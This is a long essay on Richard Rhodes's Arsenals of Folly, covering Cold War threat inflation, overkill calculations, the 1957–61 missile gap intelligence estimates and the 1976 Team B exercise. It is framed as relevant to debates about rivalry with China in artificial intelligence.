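# Richard Rhodes's Arsenals of Folly and the case against inflated fears of China's AI

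## What Rhodes argues: threat inflation and overkill

*Arsenals of Folly* (2007), by the American journalist and historian Richard Rhodes, is a history of the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It is the third of his four books on the nuclear age, after *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which won a Pulitzer Prize, and *Dark Sun* (1995), on the hydrogen bomb. The fourth, *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010), covers the years after the Cold War. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the history of the arms race to argue that Americans are overrating China.

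Most of the book concerns the last stretch of the arms race, despite its subtitle, *The Making of the Nuclear Arms Race*. John Newhouse writes in his Arms Control Today review, *A Somber Trip Down Memory Lane*, that it focuses on the presidencies of Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. The climax is the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons but could not resolve their disagreement over Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space.

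Rhodes wanted to know why the United States and the Soviet Union built so many weapons when a few would have been enough. He gave his answer most plainly in a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York (Rhodes, Rosenthal and Myers 2007, *Arsenals of Folly*) and in a later interview (Joseph Walker's *Richard Rhodes*). The question is hard because the leaders knew this. Robert McNamara, John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, told Rhodes that neither he nor the president would have accepted any decision that led to even one bomb falling on an American city. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that he could not sleep for three nights after his first briefing on the weapons, until he decided that he would never use them.

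Deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. It fails if the attacker can carry out a successful first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Most of these fears centred on the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based rocket able to carry a warhead between the United States and the Soviet Union. US intelligence agencies recorded their agreed judgments about Soviet forces, along with any dissents, in National Intelligence Estimates.

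### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more capable or more hostile than the evidence available at the time supports. A figure that later proves too high may have been a fair reading of thin information, and Rhodes grants that much of the information was thin. He said in the 2007 talk that, until the first spy satellites, the United States did not have good enough intelligence to know for certain where the Soviet Union stood.

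A worst-case estimate forecasts the most a rival could do, and military planners have good reason to want one. It misleads when someone reads it as a forecast of what the rival will probably do. A speaker can therefore inflate a threat while drawing on a sound document, by leaving out that the estimate is a worst case.

Threat inflation can also start with deception by the rival. Khrushchev claimed that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, as the historian Timothy Naftali recalls in *Reviving the Great Man Theory* in The New York Sun, but the claim was false. Khrushchev's exaggeration would excuse an analyst who believed it, but not a politician who kept repeating it after better evidence came in.

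Some writers include motive in their definition of threat inflation. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* describes it as a kind of theatre, meant to confuse and excite an audience until it supports some policy. The definition used here leaves motive out, because a gap between claim and evidence is easier to check than a state of mind. The political scientist John Mueller (2005) mainly discusses Cold War exaggeration, but he also recalls that people underestimated threats in the 1930s. Some assumed that the next war would annihilate humanity, and concluded that Hitler could not possibly be willing to risk one.

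Rhodes alleges a motive. He calls threat inflation "crucial to maintaining the defense budgets of the Cold War" and describes fear as "part of the program" because it delivered reliable votes, in a passage quoted by the blog review *Threat Inflation* (2008). He develops the charge in chapters 6 and 7, both titled "The Sorcerer's Apprentices" (starting on pages 102 and 118). They cover officials and advisers who fought arms control from the 1970s on, among them Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney, Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz. The campaign also included Team B, the outside panels that reassessed the CIA's evidence on Soviet forces in 1976.

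Alexander Zaitchik's *Megatons and Memory Holes* (2007), a review that follows Rhodes closely, dates threat inflation from 1950, when Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote NSC-68, a policy paper calling for a massive arms build-up. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, later admitted that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top government. Zaitchik concludes that the arms race began with a conscious lie, but the quotation shows only that Acheson wanted to alarm people, not whether the paper's claims went beyond what officials then knew. The paper's rhetoric was also not enough to win approval by itself. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, President Truman approved the paper only after war broke out in Korea in June 1950. He then tripled the defence budget.

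### Overkill

Overkill is destructive capacity beyond what any stated purpose of an arsenal requires. Measuring it takes a stated purpose and an estimate of how many bombs that purpose requires. Jonathan Schell's review in The Nation, *A Colder War*, quotes an estimate that Rhodes takes from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner thought it reasonable to count one bomb per city. He said that fifty bombs "would probably put a society out of business", and that 300 each on the United States and the Soviet Union would destroy their civilisations.

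If the purpose is to be able to destroy the other side's civilisation, each country needs 300 bombs, or 600 between them. Schell puts their joint peak at 65,000, about 108 times as many.

Estimates of the peak vary, including Rhodes's own. Patsilelis, in *'Apocalyptic accumulation' of nuclear firepower*, cites the book's figure of about 50,000 bombs and warheads worldwide by the mid-1980s, while Rhodes gave a range of 50,000 to 70,000 in the talk. That range is 83 to 117 times Wiesner's 600, and the argument does not depend on which end is right. By the time Jason Epstein reviewed the book, in *Jason Epstein on the Nuclear Threat*, the world total had fallen to 27,000, still 45 times Wiesner's figure.

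Strategists have a good reply to this. Wiesner's 300 are bombs that arrive, and an arsenal that exists to retaliate has to survive a first strike before it can deliver anything. If a country expects to lose nine weapons in ten, it must build 3,000 to have 300 left. Some of those will then fail in flight. The allowances multiply quickly:

| Assumption | Each side needs | Both sides need | Peak of 65,000 as a multiple |
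|---|---|---|---|
| Every weapon arrives | 300 | 600 | 108 |
| Half are lost | 600 | 1,200 | 54 |
| 90% are lost | 3,000 | 6,000 | 11 |
| 90% are lost, and half the rest fail | 6,000 | 12,000 | 5 |

Even under the table's most pessimistic assumptions, the peak of 65,000 weapons was five times as many as needed. That total would have been justified only if each side expected less than 1% of its weapons to reach their targets.

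American officials did a similar calculation in the early 1960s. Rhodes says in the talk that McNamara's staff calculated that about 300 warheads would do as much damage to the Soviet Union as anyone could need, and McNamara doubled that to 600 to allow for a 50% failure rate. The Air Force asked for 10,000 missiles, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut to 3,000. Kennedy settled on 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. He had campaigned on a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs, and felt he could not build only 600. By this account, the survivability argument explains 300 of the 1,000 missiles, and the last 400 were a concession to politics and the military.

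A harder objection for Rhodes to answer is that cities are the wrong targets. Under a policy called counterforce, a country aims at the enemy's nuclear weapons to limit the damage it would suffer. This takes more warheads than aiming at cities, and the number has no natural ceiling. If each missile carries one warhead, for example, each side might want 300 warheads for cities and two more for every enemy missile. If one side has 1,000 missiles, the other needs 2,300, and the first then needs 4,900, so no pair of totals satisfies both. Missiles with several warheads change the numbers, but each side's requirement still rises with the other's arsenal.

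Because counterforce is a stated purpose, even a very large arsenal may not be overkill under this definition. The dispute then shifts from arithmetic to whether counterforce makes sense. Rhodes thinks it does not, because some warheads always get through. He relies on McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who wrote in 1969 that leaders would recognise in advance that a decision costing them one city was a catastrophic blunder.

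Against this, Nitze liked to say that superiority at the highest level of violence gives a country the advantage at every lower level, including the negotiating table. Rhodes conceded in the talk that this "may well be true", but in the book he argues against it, citing the political scientist Jacek Kugler, who found that nuclear powers lost their disputes with non-nuclear states about as often as they won them. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a reader's commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if nuclear weapons deter states from starting disputes, the disputes they prevented are missing from Kugler's sample. That objection seems right, but it leaves open whether a larger arsenal brings more influence. Schell reports that the strategists themselves fell back on "psychological" grounds, arguing that superiority mattered because people believed it did,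 and he remarks that they might have tried to correct that belief.

The military's approach to targeting led to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which would have sent the whole strategic force against Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and China, whether or not China was in the war. When a Navy officer asked about leaving China out, General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command replied that it would "screw up the plan". Officials estimated that the plan would kill 285 million people. Rhodes loosely dates it to the mid-1950s, but the forum notes tie the figure to SIOP-62, the version from the start of the 1960s. The planners counted only deaths from blast. Rhodes argues that nuclear weapons kill mainly by fire, and that the true toll would have been between one and two billion. Leaving out fire also enlarges an arsenal, because planners then think each target needs more bombs.

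In 2007, Rhodes pointed to China as a country that had resisted all this. He told the Carnegie Council that it had only 20 ICBMs, and that a Chinese graduate student had explained to him that half might fail but ten were plenty. Rhodes thought two were plenty. The example is now out of date. *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (Robinson, 2024) reports that by May 2024 China had nearly 500 warheads, was on pace to triple that number by 2035, and had built three new fields of ICBM silos. These totals count warheads rather than ICBMs, so they can't be compared directly with Rhodes's 20. The expansion weakens his case in one respect, because the government he cited as content with a minimal arsenal evidently no longer is. But the expansion alone doesn't show what the new weapons are for. With about 1,500 warheads, China could lose four in five and still have Wiesner's 300. A cautious government might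 want an arsenal that size just to be able to retaliate, but it would also be a useful start on a more ambitious force.

### The other causes

Rhodes treats threat inflation as one of several causes of the arms buildup, and some of the others would have operated without it. When Walker asked him why the Americans and the Russians built so many weapons, he answered at length without mentioning exaggerated estimates. His first explanation was that neither side knew how many weapons were enough.

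In the 2007 talk, Rhodes gave most weight to what he called a category mistake, treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones. His example is again Nitze, who surveyed the bomb damage in Japan after the Second World War, compared Hiroshima with firebombed Tokyo, and decided that atomic bombs were not much more destructive. Nitze overlooked that one aircraft with one bomb had done damage that otherwise took a fleet. With conventional weapons, more is usually better, and someone who thinks of nuclear weapons in the same way never reaches a point at which to stop. Rhodes traced the mistake to a fear that whoever had fewer weapons was exposed. Patsilelis connects this fear to the war as well, because strategists who had seen Dresden and Tokyo burn could imagine the same happening to American cities.

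Money also contributed to the buildup. After 1945 only the Air Force had nuclear weapons, and Rhodes told Walker that it soon realised that whoever chose the targets determined how many bombs and bombers were needed, and that more bombers meant a larger share of the defence budget. By the early 1950s the Air Force had 47% of it. The other services then said they needed nuclear weapons too, submarines for the Navy and cannon for the Army. Prestige also encouraged large arsenals, because they marked a country as a major power. Rhodes said Margaret Thatcher was horrified at the idea of abolition partly because nuclear weapons were among the few things that still gave Britain standing.

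On the Soviet side, Rhodes blames the planned economy. Every factory, whether it made warheads or lawn mowers, was supposed to produce 120% of its annual goal. He admits that this sounds trivial but thinks it was "most of the reason" the Soviet Union built twice as many weapons as the United States. He also cites the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which a Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart that the United States would never do this to the Soviets again.

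These Soviet causes limit how much threat inflation can explain. If the two-to-one ratio held at the peak, some 43,000 of the 65,000 weapons were Soviet. American exaggeration could have added to that number only indirectly, by enlarging an American arsenal that Moscow then tried to match. Epstein's account is simpler than Rhodes's but less plausible. He attributes the world's 50,000 weapons to exaggeration by Perle and other members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby against arms control. But according to Zaitchik, the committee campaigned from 1975, more than a decade after the United States had a plan to kill 285 million people.

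### How reviewers took it

Newspaper reviews were mostly favorable. Matthews (2007), in *Of Nukes and Neocons*, ranked the series with Taylor Branch's trilogy on America in the King years, and Schell called Rhodes the writer whom the nuclear age had found. Newhouse, who had written a history of the arms talks himself, was less enthusiastic. He thought Rhodes was "not breaking a lot of new ground", though the book had some new information and useful insights. But he agreed with Rhodes's main charge, writing that the opponents of arms control had corrupted the CIA's leadership, distorted the estimates and inflated the threat.

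Others objected to the politics. According to The Week's round-up, *Arsenals of Folly*, Gabriel Schoenfeld complained in Commentary that anger over the Iraq war had led Rhodes to recast the whole arms race as one-sided fearmongering. The publisher somewhat invited this complaint with its description of the book, reproduced on CISAC's *Arsenals of Folly* page at Stanford, which traces the "fake intelligence and threat inflation" of the George W. Bush administration back to the Reagan years. According to the forum notes, Rhodes is also careless in adding up what the race cost. He repeats an estimate that a dollar of domestic investment yields 20 to 25 cents of extra production every year forever, a far higher return than any in the historical record.

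Naftali's review is most damaging to Rhodes's argument about causes. He found that Rhodes offers an unfocused list (American hubris, the military-industrial complex, misperception, fear), explores each item tentatively and establishes none. He also denied that the neoconservatives, the faction around Perle and Wolfowitz, were unusual in overestimating Soviet power. Traditional conservatives, hawkish Democrats and moderate Republicans had all done so at one time or another, and the Soviets had encouraged it as a matter of policy since Khrushchev's boasts.

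## The missile gap: what was estimated and what was there

The missile gap that American officials and politicians warned of between 1957 and 1961 did not exist. The CIA and the State Department's Office of the Historian have since published many of the secret estimates, so anyone can compare them with what politicians said and with the missiles the Soviet Union actually had.

A similar scare over bombers, the "bomber gap," came first. From 1954 to 1957, National Intelligence Estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, writes in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built just 93 in all, and that design flaws kept them from reaching the continental United States. Those figures cover only one type of aircraft. In February 1960,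 in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the US intelligence agencies put all Soviet heavy bombers at 135, a far smaller force than the American one.

### From Sputnik to the satellite photographs

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October and 3 November it launched the first two satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2, from the same test range. Four days after the second launch, a panel appointed by President Eisenhower delivered the Gaither Report. Greg Thielmann, a former Foreign Service officer, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians. Belfield attributes the claim of a missile gap to the panel. The report was secret, but newspapers soon discussed it, one under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital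 to Survival".

In December 1957 the intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*. They expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Soviet testing then went more slowly than expected. A CIA memorandum of February 1959, *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities*, records that the agencies postponed the date for the first ten missiles by six months in May 1958. In November they increased the time they expected the Soviets to need to build up to 500 missiles from two years to three.

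Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, which Belfield quotes, he says the secret predictions peaked that summer, with forecasts of several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could retaliate. He worked 70-hour weeks. He and his colleague Alain Enthoven did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The forecasts he remembers were higher than the agencies' joint figures, which went no higher than 500. They were closer to those of the Air Force, which according to Thielmann expected 500 by 1960.

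Public estimates were higher still. Military Wiki traces the phrase "missile gap" to a speech by Senator John F. Kennedy in August 1958. It also cites a 1959 article by the columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed that classified intelligence pointed to as many as 1,500 Soviet ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Even the Air Force, in its dissent from the February 1960 estimate, expected only 640 on launchers by 1963, with 160 more in reserve.

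By 1960 the joint estimate was falling. In February the agencies expected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of that year and 140 to 200 a year later. By August they could no longer agree on one range, so *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* set out three possible programmes, which would give the Soviets 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the lowest, the head of the CIA the middle one and the Air Force the highest. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives their respective forecasts for mid-1961 as 50, 150 and 200.

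Later that August the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite began to reveal more of Soviet territory. In June 1961 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. On 21 September *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. A month later the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, let Moscow know in a speech that Washington had seen through its bluff. Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

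The true numbers in the table come from two sources. Thielmann reports that the Soviets had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and the space historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, gives a figure of four for the whole period of the controversy. The first three rows count missiles, and the rest count launchers.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs projected | Projected for | True number |
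|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 | mid-1959 to mid-1960 | 2 at most |
| August 1958 | 100 | 1960 | 2 |
| August 1958 | 500 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 35 | mid-1960 | 2 at most |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) | mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 | 4 |

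### How the analysts reached their numbers

The early projections were calculations of what Soviet industry could produce. In December 1957 the analysts assumed that the Soviets would start at six or seven missiles a month and take 10 to 14 months to reach a peak of 40 a month. The Soviets would need to build more than 700 missiles to deliver 500 to launch sites, because many would be used for testing and training. If output rose steadily for a year, they would build about 280 missiles in that year, and at 40 a month they would pass 700 about 11 months later. The total time would be just under two years, which is the short end of the forecast.

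The projections rested on weak assumptions. The analysts wrote that they had no direct evidence of launch sites or preparations for mass production, and that they had picked the figure of 500 arbitrarily. In August 1958, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* included a footnote to both the 100 and the 500, warning that these figures measured Soviet capacity, not probable stockpiles. The projections were worst-case estimates or close to it, and were labelled as such. But the analysts also wrote that the Soviets would seek a large force as quickly as they could, which encouraged readers to treat the capacity figures as a Soviet plan.

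According to Thielmann, the public debate then compared what the Soviets could build with what the United States planned to build. Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's defence secretary, told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had covered what the Soviets could theoretically build, and that the new one was the first to cover what they probably would build. The analysts had based it on how many missiles Soviet planners would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could cripple the American bomber bases, but that this would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They settled on 140 to 200. This method was more realistic than multiplying factory output by time, but it still depended on a guess about Soviet intentions, and the analysts had no confirmed launch site to check it against.

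In June 1961 the analysts assumed that a single large factory made 10 to 15 missiles a month at its peak, about a third of the rate assumed in 1957. That would have left 125 to 200 missiles for military use. By then they thought that launch sites, which took 18 to 24 months to build, limited the force more than production did. They had examined about 100 suspected areas and were still considering about a dozen, none of them confirmed. They believed that at least two to four sites were working and that a typical site had four or six launchers, which comes to 8 to 24 launchers. Yet they estimated 50 to 100 launchers, which would take 10 to 15 sites, partly to allow for sites they had probably missed.

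That allowance accounts for most of the June figure. Without it, the June evidence would have given almost exactly the range the agencies adopted in September. The match is partly luck, because Polyarnyy Ural, one of the two best-supported sites in June, was not among the five confirmed or possible complexes they listed then.

### Why the figures stood

Analysts had reason to make some allowance for missing evidence. The U-2 spy plane could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and its flights over the country stopped in May 1960, after the Soviets shot one down. The search became harder that same year, when the Soviets successfully tested a longer-range missile. The earlier version could reach most of the United States only from the far north-west or the Far East, but the new one could do so from almost anywhere along the Soviet railways. Day writes that as long as some territory remained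 unphotographed, Air Force generals such as Curtis LeMay could insist that the missiles were there. Lacking better evidence, analysts argued over how much factory floor each missile needed.

Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by exaggerating Soviet missile strength. When his son once asked why, he replied, according to Thielmann, that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The analysts had a warning that he was bluffing. According to a footnote in the CIA's June 1961 annex, senior Soviet officers had dismissed claims of hundreds of ICBMs as "idle talk", meant to impress the West. But the same officers expected the Soviet Union to have such a force eventually, so the report gave little help in estimating how many missiles it already had. Soviet missile production was also considerable. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets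 had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

### Did the 1961 estimate find four missiles?

Ellsberg writes in his memoir that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, against about 40 American ones. Belfield repeats this and dates the discovery to 7 June 1961. He and Christian Ruhl also repeat the ten-to-one ratio in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

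The declassified texts contradict both the number and the date. The June estimate was 50 to 100, which would have put the Soviets ahead, and the September estimate was 10 to 25. The low end of the September range allowed for a few launchers at the Tyuratam test range and at one operational complex, "perhaps Plesetsk". A count of four may appear in lines that are still classified, but it was not the agencies' estimate of the whole force. Ellsberg was right about how many missiles there were, as far as historians now know, but wrong about what the agencies estimated. On the September figures, the United States led by between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1, so there was still no missile gap, but the analysts of 1961 were less certain than Ellsberg makes them sound.

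Ellsberg also noted that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test, and concluded that Khrushchev had evidently given up a first-strike force in the only years when one might have worked. He thought this all but destroyed the premise that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. The September analysts had a more mundane explanation: the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one. The two explanations are compatible, since a government determined to disarm the United States by 1961 would probably have put up with a clumsy missile. But the decision to wait does not show what Soviet leaders meant to do with the better missiles, and the analysts still expected them to want several hundred.

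### Honest error or Air Force interest?

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were dismissing the lack of sightings as insufficient evidence, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". By June 1961 he and his Navy counterpart put the Soviet force at "a few" launchers. They argued that the missile weighed about twice as much as the American Atlas and needed railways and fuel that could not be stored in it, so the Soviets could hardly have hidden many sites. They added that no prototype launch site had appeared at the test range until 1960.

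The Air Force's intelligence chief drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of sightings. He estimated at least 120 launchers in mid-1961 and 850 by mid-1964. He took Soviet secrecy as a sign of the programme's importance, and wrote that if some suspected sites proved false, others would "undoubtedly" replace them. By that reasoning, a failed search could never be strong evidence against his estimate. He lowered it because of the satellite photographs, but in September he still put the mid-1961 force at about 50.

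The Air Force would operate any new American missiles, and a large Soviet force was a good argument for buying more of them. Thielmann emphasises this benefit but concedes that the motive is hard to prove. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them an interest in low estimates, so their accuracy does not show that they were disinterested. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet in June 1961 it estimated 75 to 125 launchers, more than the CIA did. Its intelligence chief also wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could possibly have, which he put at 200, though he said half that number was more likely.

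Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a retrospective published by the CIA, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", but it lists biased analysis among the causes, along with Soviet secrecy, poor collection and deception. The joint estimates fell as evidence came in, though sometimes slowly. The CIA's memorandum explains that in November 1958 the agencies kept their date for the first Soviet missiles despite the shortage of tests, partly because they suspected that Soviet testing differed from what they had expected. British intelligence had much the same raw material and did better on ICBMs because its analysts made different assumptions, though it did poorly on medium-range missiles. Uncertainty alone therefore can't explain the American error.

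### What Kennedy knew

Allen Dulles, the CIA director, briefed Kennedy for about two hours on 23 July 1960, including on Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Day uses a letter from Dulles to disprove the old story that Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year because nobody had shown him the intelligence.

But the briefing may not have told Kennedy that the gap was false, because the joint estimate at the time still projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961. When Kennedy said on television in October that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s, he had some support in secret intelligence. He was wrong to present a disputed projection as a certainty. According to a study that Thielmann quotes, Kennedy also preferred the Air Force's numbers to what administration officials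 had told him.

### Did the gap cause the American build-up?

Belfield argues that fear of the gap set off an American "sprint" (a crash programme begun because a rival seems to be running one), which plausibly brought ICBMs forward by about five years. The dates count against the strongest version of this claim. His own timeline includes a failed American test on 11 June 1957, before the first successful Soviet test. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty.

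The scare may still have made the build-up faster and larger. Bird and Bird write that the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes in reaction to the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik launch of 1957. Those were real achievements, so an accurate forecast of Soviet deployments might not have prevented this reaction.

The gap also can't explain the eventual size of the American force in any simple way. After September 1961 the agencies expected only 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, yet the United States went on to build 1,000 Minutemen. That is hard to reconcile with John Gresham's account for Warfare History Network, which says that McNamara wanted to match the Soviet force and so depended on the estimates. If Kennedy's campaign promises helped to produce the last 400 Minutemen, as Rhodes says, the missile gap affected the arsenal mainly through a political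 commitment that remained after the estimates fell.

### Who inflated the threat

Whether the missile gap was threat inflation depends on who was speaking. The joint estimates of 1957 and 1958 mostly did not inflate the threat, because the analysts stated how little they knew and labelled their figures as capacity. The estimate of June 1961 is harder to judge, since the analysts at least doubled what their evidence supported but gave their reasons and printed the dissents. The Air Force did inflate the threat, at least by 1961, whatever its motives, because its figures depended on treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Alsop did so more plainly, with a number about twice the Air Force's. Kennedy did too, mainly by presenting his numbers with too much certainty.

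## Team B: what happened when outsiders reread the evidence

In the 1970s critics began to complain that American intelligence had made the Soviet Union look too weak. Albert Wohlstetter, a leading specialist on nuclear weapons, published the charge in 1974. According to Richard Pipes's summary in *Team B* (1986), Wohlstetter argued that the public remembered the missile gap and believed the agencies had exaggerated the Soviet nuclear threat, when they had persistently underestimated it.

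Wohlstetter had a good case on the ICBMs of the 1960s. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to think the Soviets wanted to match the American number, and they did not forecast a Soviet lead until 1968. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254 modern ICBMs, more than the 1,000 Minutemen the United States built. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the agencies now underestimated the Soviet force by about as many launchers as they had overestimated it in the previous decade, but the error was a far smaller share of the force. An error of 200 launchers, for example, would be fifty times the four ICBMs the Soviets had in 1961 but only 16% of their 1970 force.

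Supporters of arms control replied that underestimates were rare. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the estimated worst case. It cited a long false alarm over Soviet anti-missile defences, which had distorted American strategy until the early 1970s. Both sides could be right, since analysts may underestimate one weapon and overestimate another.

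The CIA's reputation suffered further when it raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. The revision made the Soviet effort look much larger, but it changed only the estimated cost of the force. The missile count, which American intelligence already knew well, did not change.

### How the exercise worked

In August 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that independent experts reread the CIA's evidence. The board was a group of business executives, retired officers and other prominent outsiders. William Colby, the CIA director, objected and offered an internal review of the agency's record instead. A former board official recalled that the review was so damning, Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept the board's proposal. Bush agreed in June 1976.

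Three panels covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers only to the panel on objectives, led by Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. He took two members from a list the CIA gave him and proposed seven others, including Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, who both appear in Rhodes's account. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel's report, states openly that the panel's members were "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel's task was to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested.

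Pipes and his colleagues had twelve weeks and read the same intelligence as the CIA's drafters, some of which they could see only at headquarters. The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met on 5 November, when the CIA sent junior analysts to face generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes recalls that one question left the agency's spokesman sitting with his mouth open, unable to answer.

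The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence endorsed outside review in principle but criticised this example of it in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). It thought the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It was less critical of the two technical panels, whose debates with the CIA's analysts had involved give and take. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Anne Cahn's history of the episode is titled *Killing Détente: The Right Attacks the CIA* (1998).

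Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the one-sided membership. He wrote that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, and that a similar experiment in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. That is a good reason to use such a panel to look for arguments the CIA had missed. It doesn't justify treating the panel's answer as the most probable one, because nobody appointed another panel to argue that the estimates were too alarming. Yet Team B's report says the evidence leaves "little reasonable doubt" that Soviet leaders wanted the greatest superiority they could get.

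### From Soviet doctrine to Soviet aims

The panel mainly accused the CIA's analysts of mirror-imaging, which means attributing one's own motives to an adversary. Most of the agency's evidence came from satellites and listening devices, which showed what the Soviets had built but not why. The analysts needed some idea of Soviet purposes to interpret it. The panel argued that the analysts had borrowed an American idea, mutual assured destruction, according to which nuclear war would be suicide for both sides and nuclear weapons are therefore useful only as a deterrent.

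Pipes and his colleagues wanted analysts to take Soviet military writings seriously instead. The writings treated war as a continuation of politics and discussed how to win a nuclear one. The panel reasoned that communist rulers would confuse their own officials if they told them things they did not mean, so the writings were good evidence of policy. It then matched the writings to Soviet civil defence, the hardening of more than 700 facilities against nuclear attack, and large missiles with several warheads each. It inferred that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and perhaps felt that they soon could.

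Team B's warning about mirror-imaging has held up better than its other claims. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing the problem, and the Senate committee agreed that the official estimates said too little about Soviet objectives to be useful. But Team B's inference from Soviet doctrine to Soviet aims is weak. Officers write about winning wars because that is their job, and a hardened command post is as useful to a country that plans to retaliate as to one that plans to attack.

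The panel also had an explanation for any evidence against its view. It attributed Soviet caution in past crises to military inferiority, and it assumed that Soviet officials who privately expressed milder views to Westerners were trying to influence foreign opinion. Pipes later reasoned similarly when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev declared nuclear war unwinnable in January 1977, attributing the statement to the publicity about Team B.

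The CIA thought that the main targets of the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, were in Europe and China, because the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, rarely practised refuelling it and had not based it for attacks on the United States. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* concedes all this but makes a fair argument about what the aircraft could do, pointing out that every Backfire seen so far could refuel in the air and that the Americans themselves relied on refuelling to reach Soviet targets with the FB-111.

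Team B's argument about the purpose of the Backfire bomber depended on a forecast, so it was using aircraft that did not yet exist as evidence of what Soviet leaders intended. The Soviets had just over 20 Backfires at two bases, and the panel expected "perhaps 500" to have left the factory by early 1984. That would have required building between five and six a month for seven years. The panel wrote that so many Backfires, together with a smaller new bomber, would seem excessive for targets near the Soviet Union.

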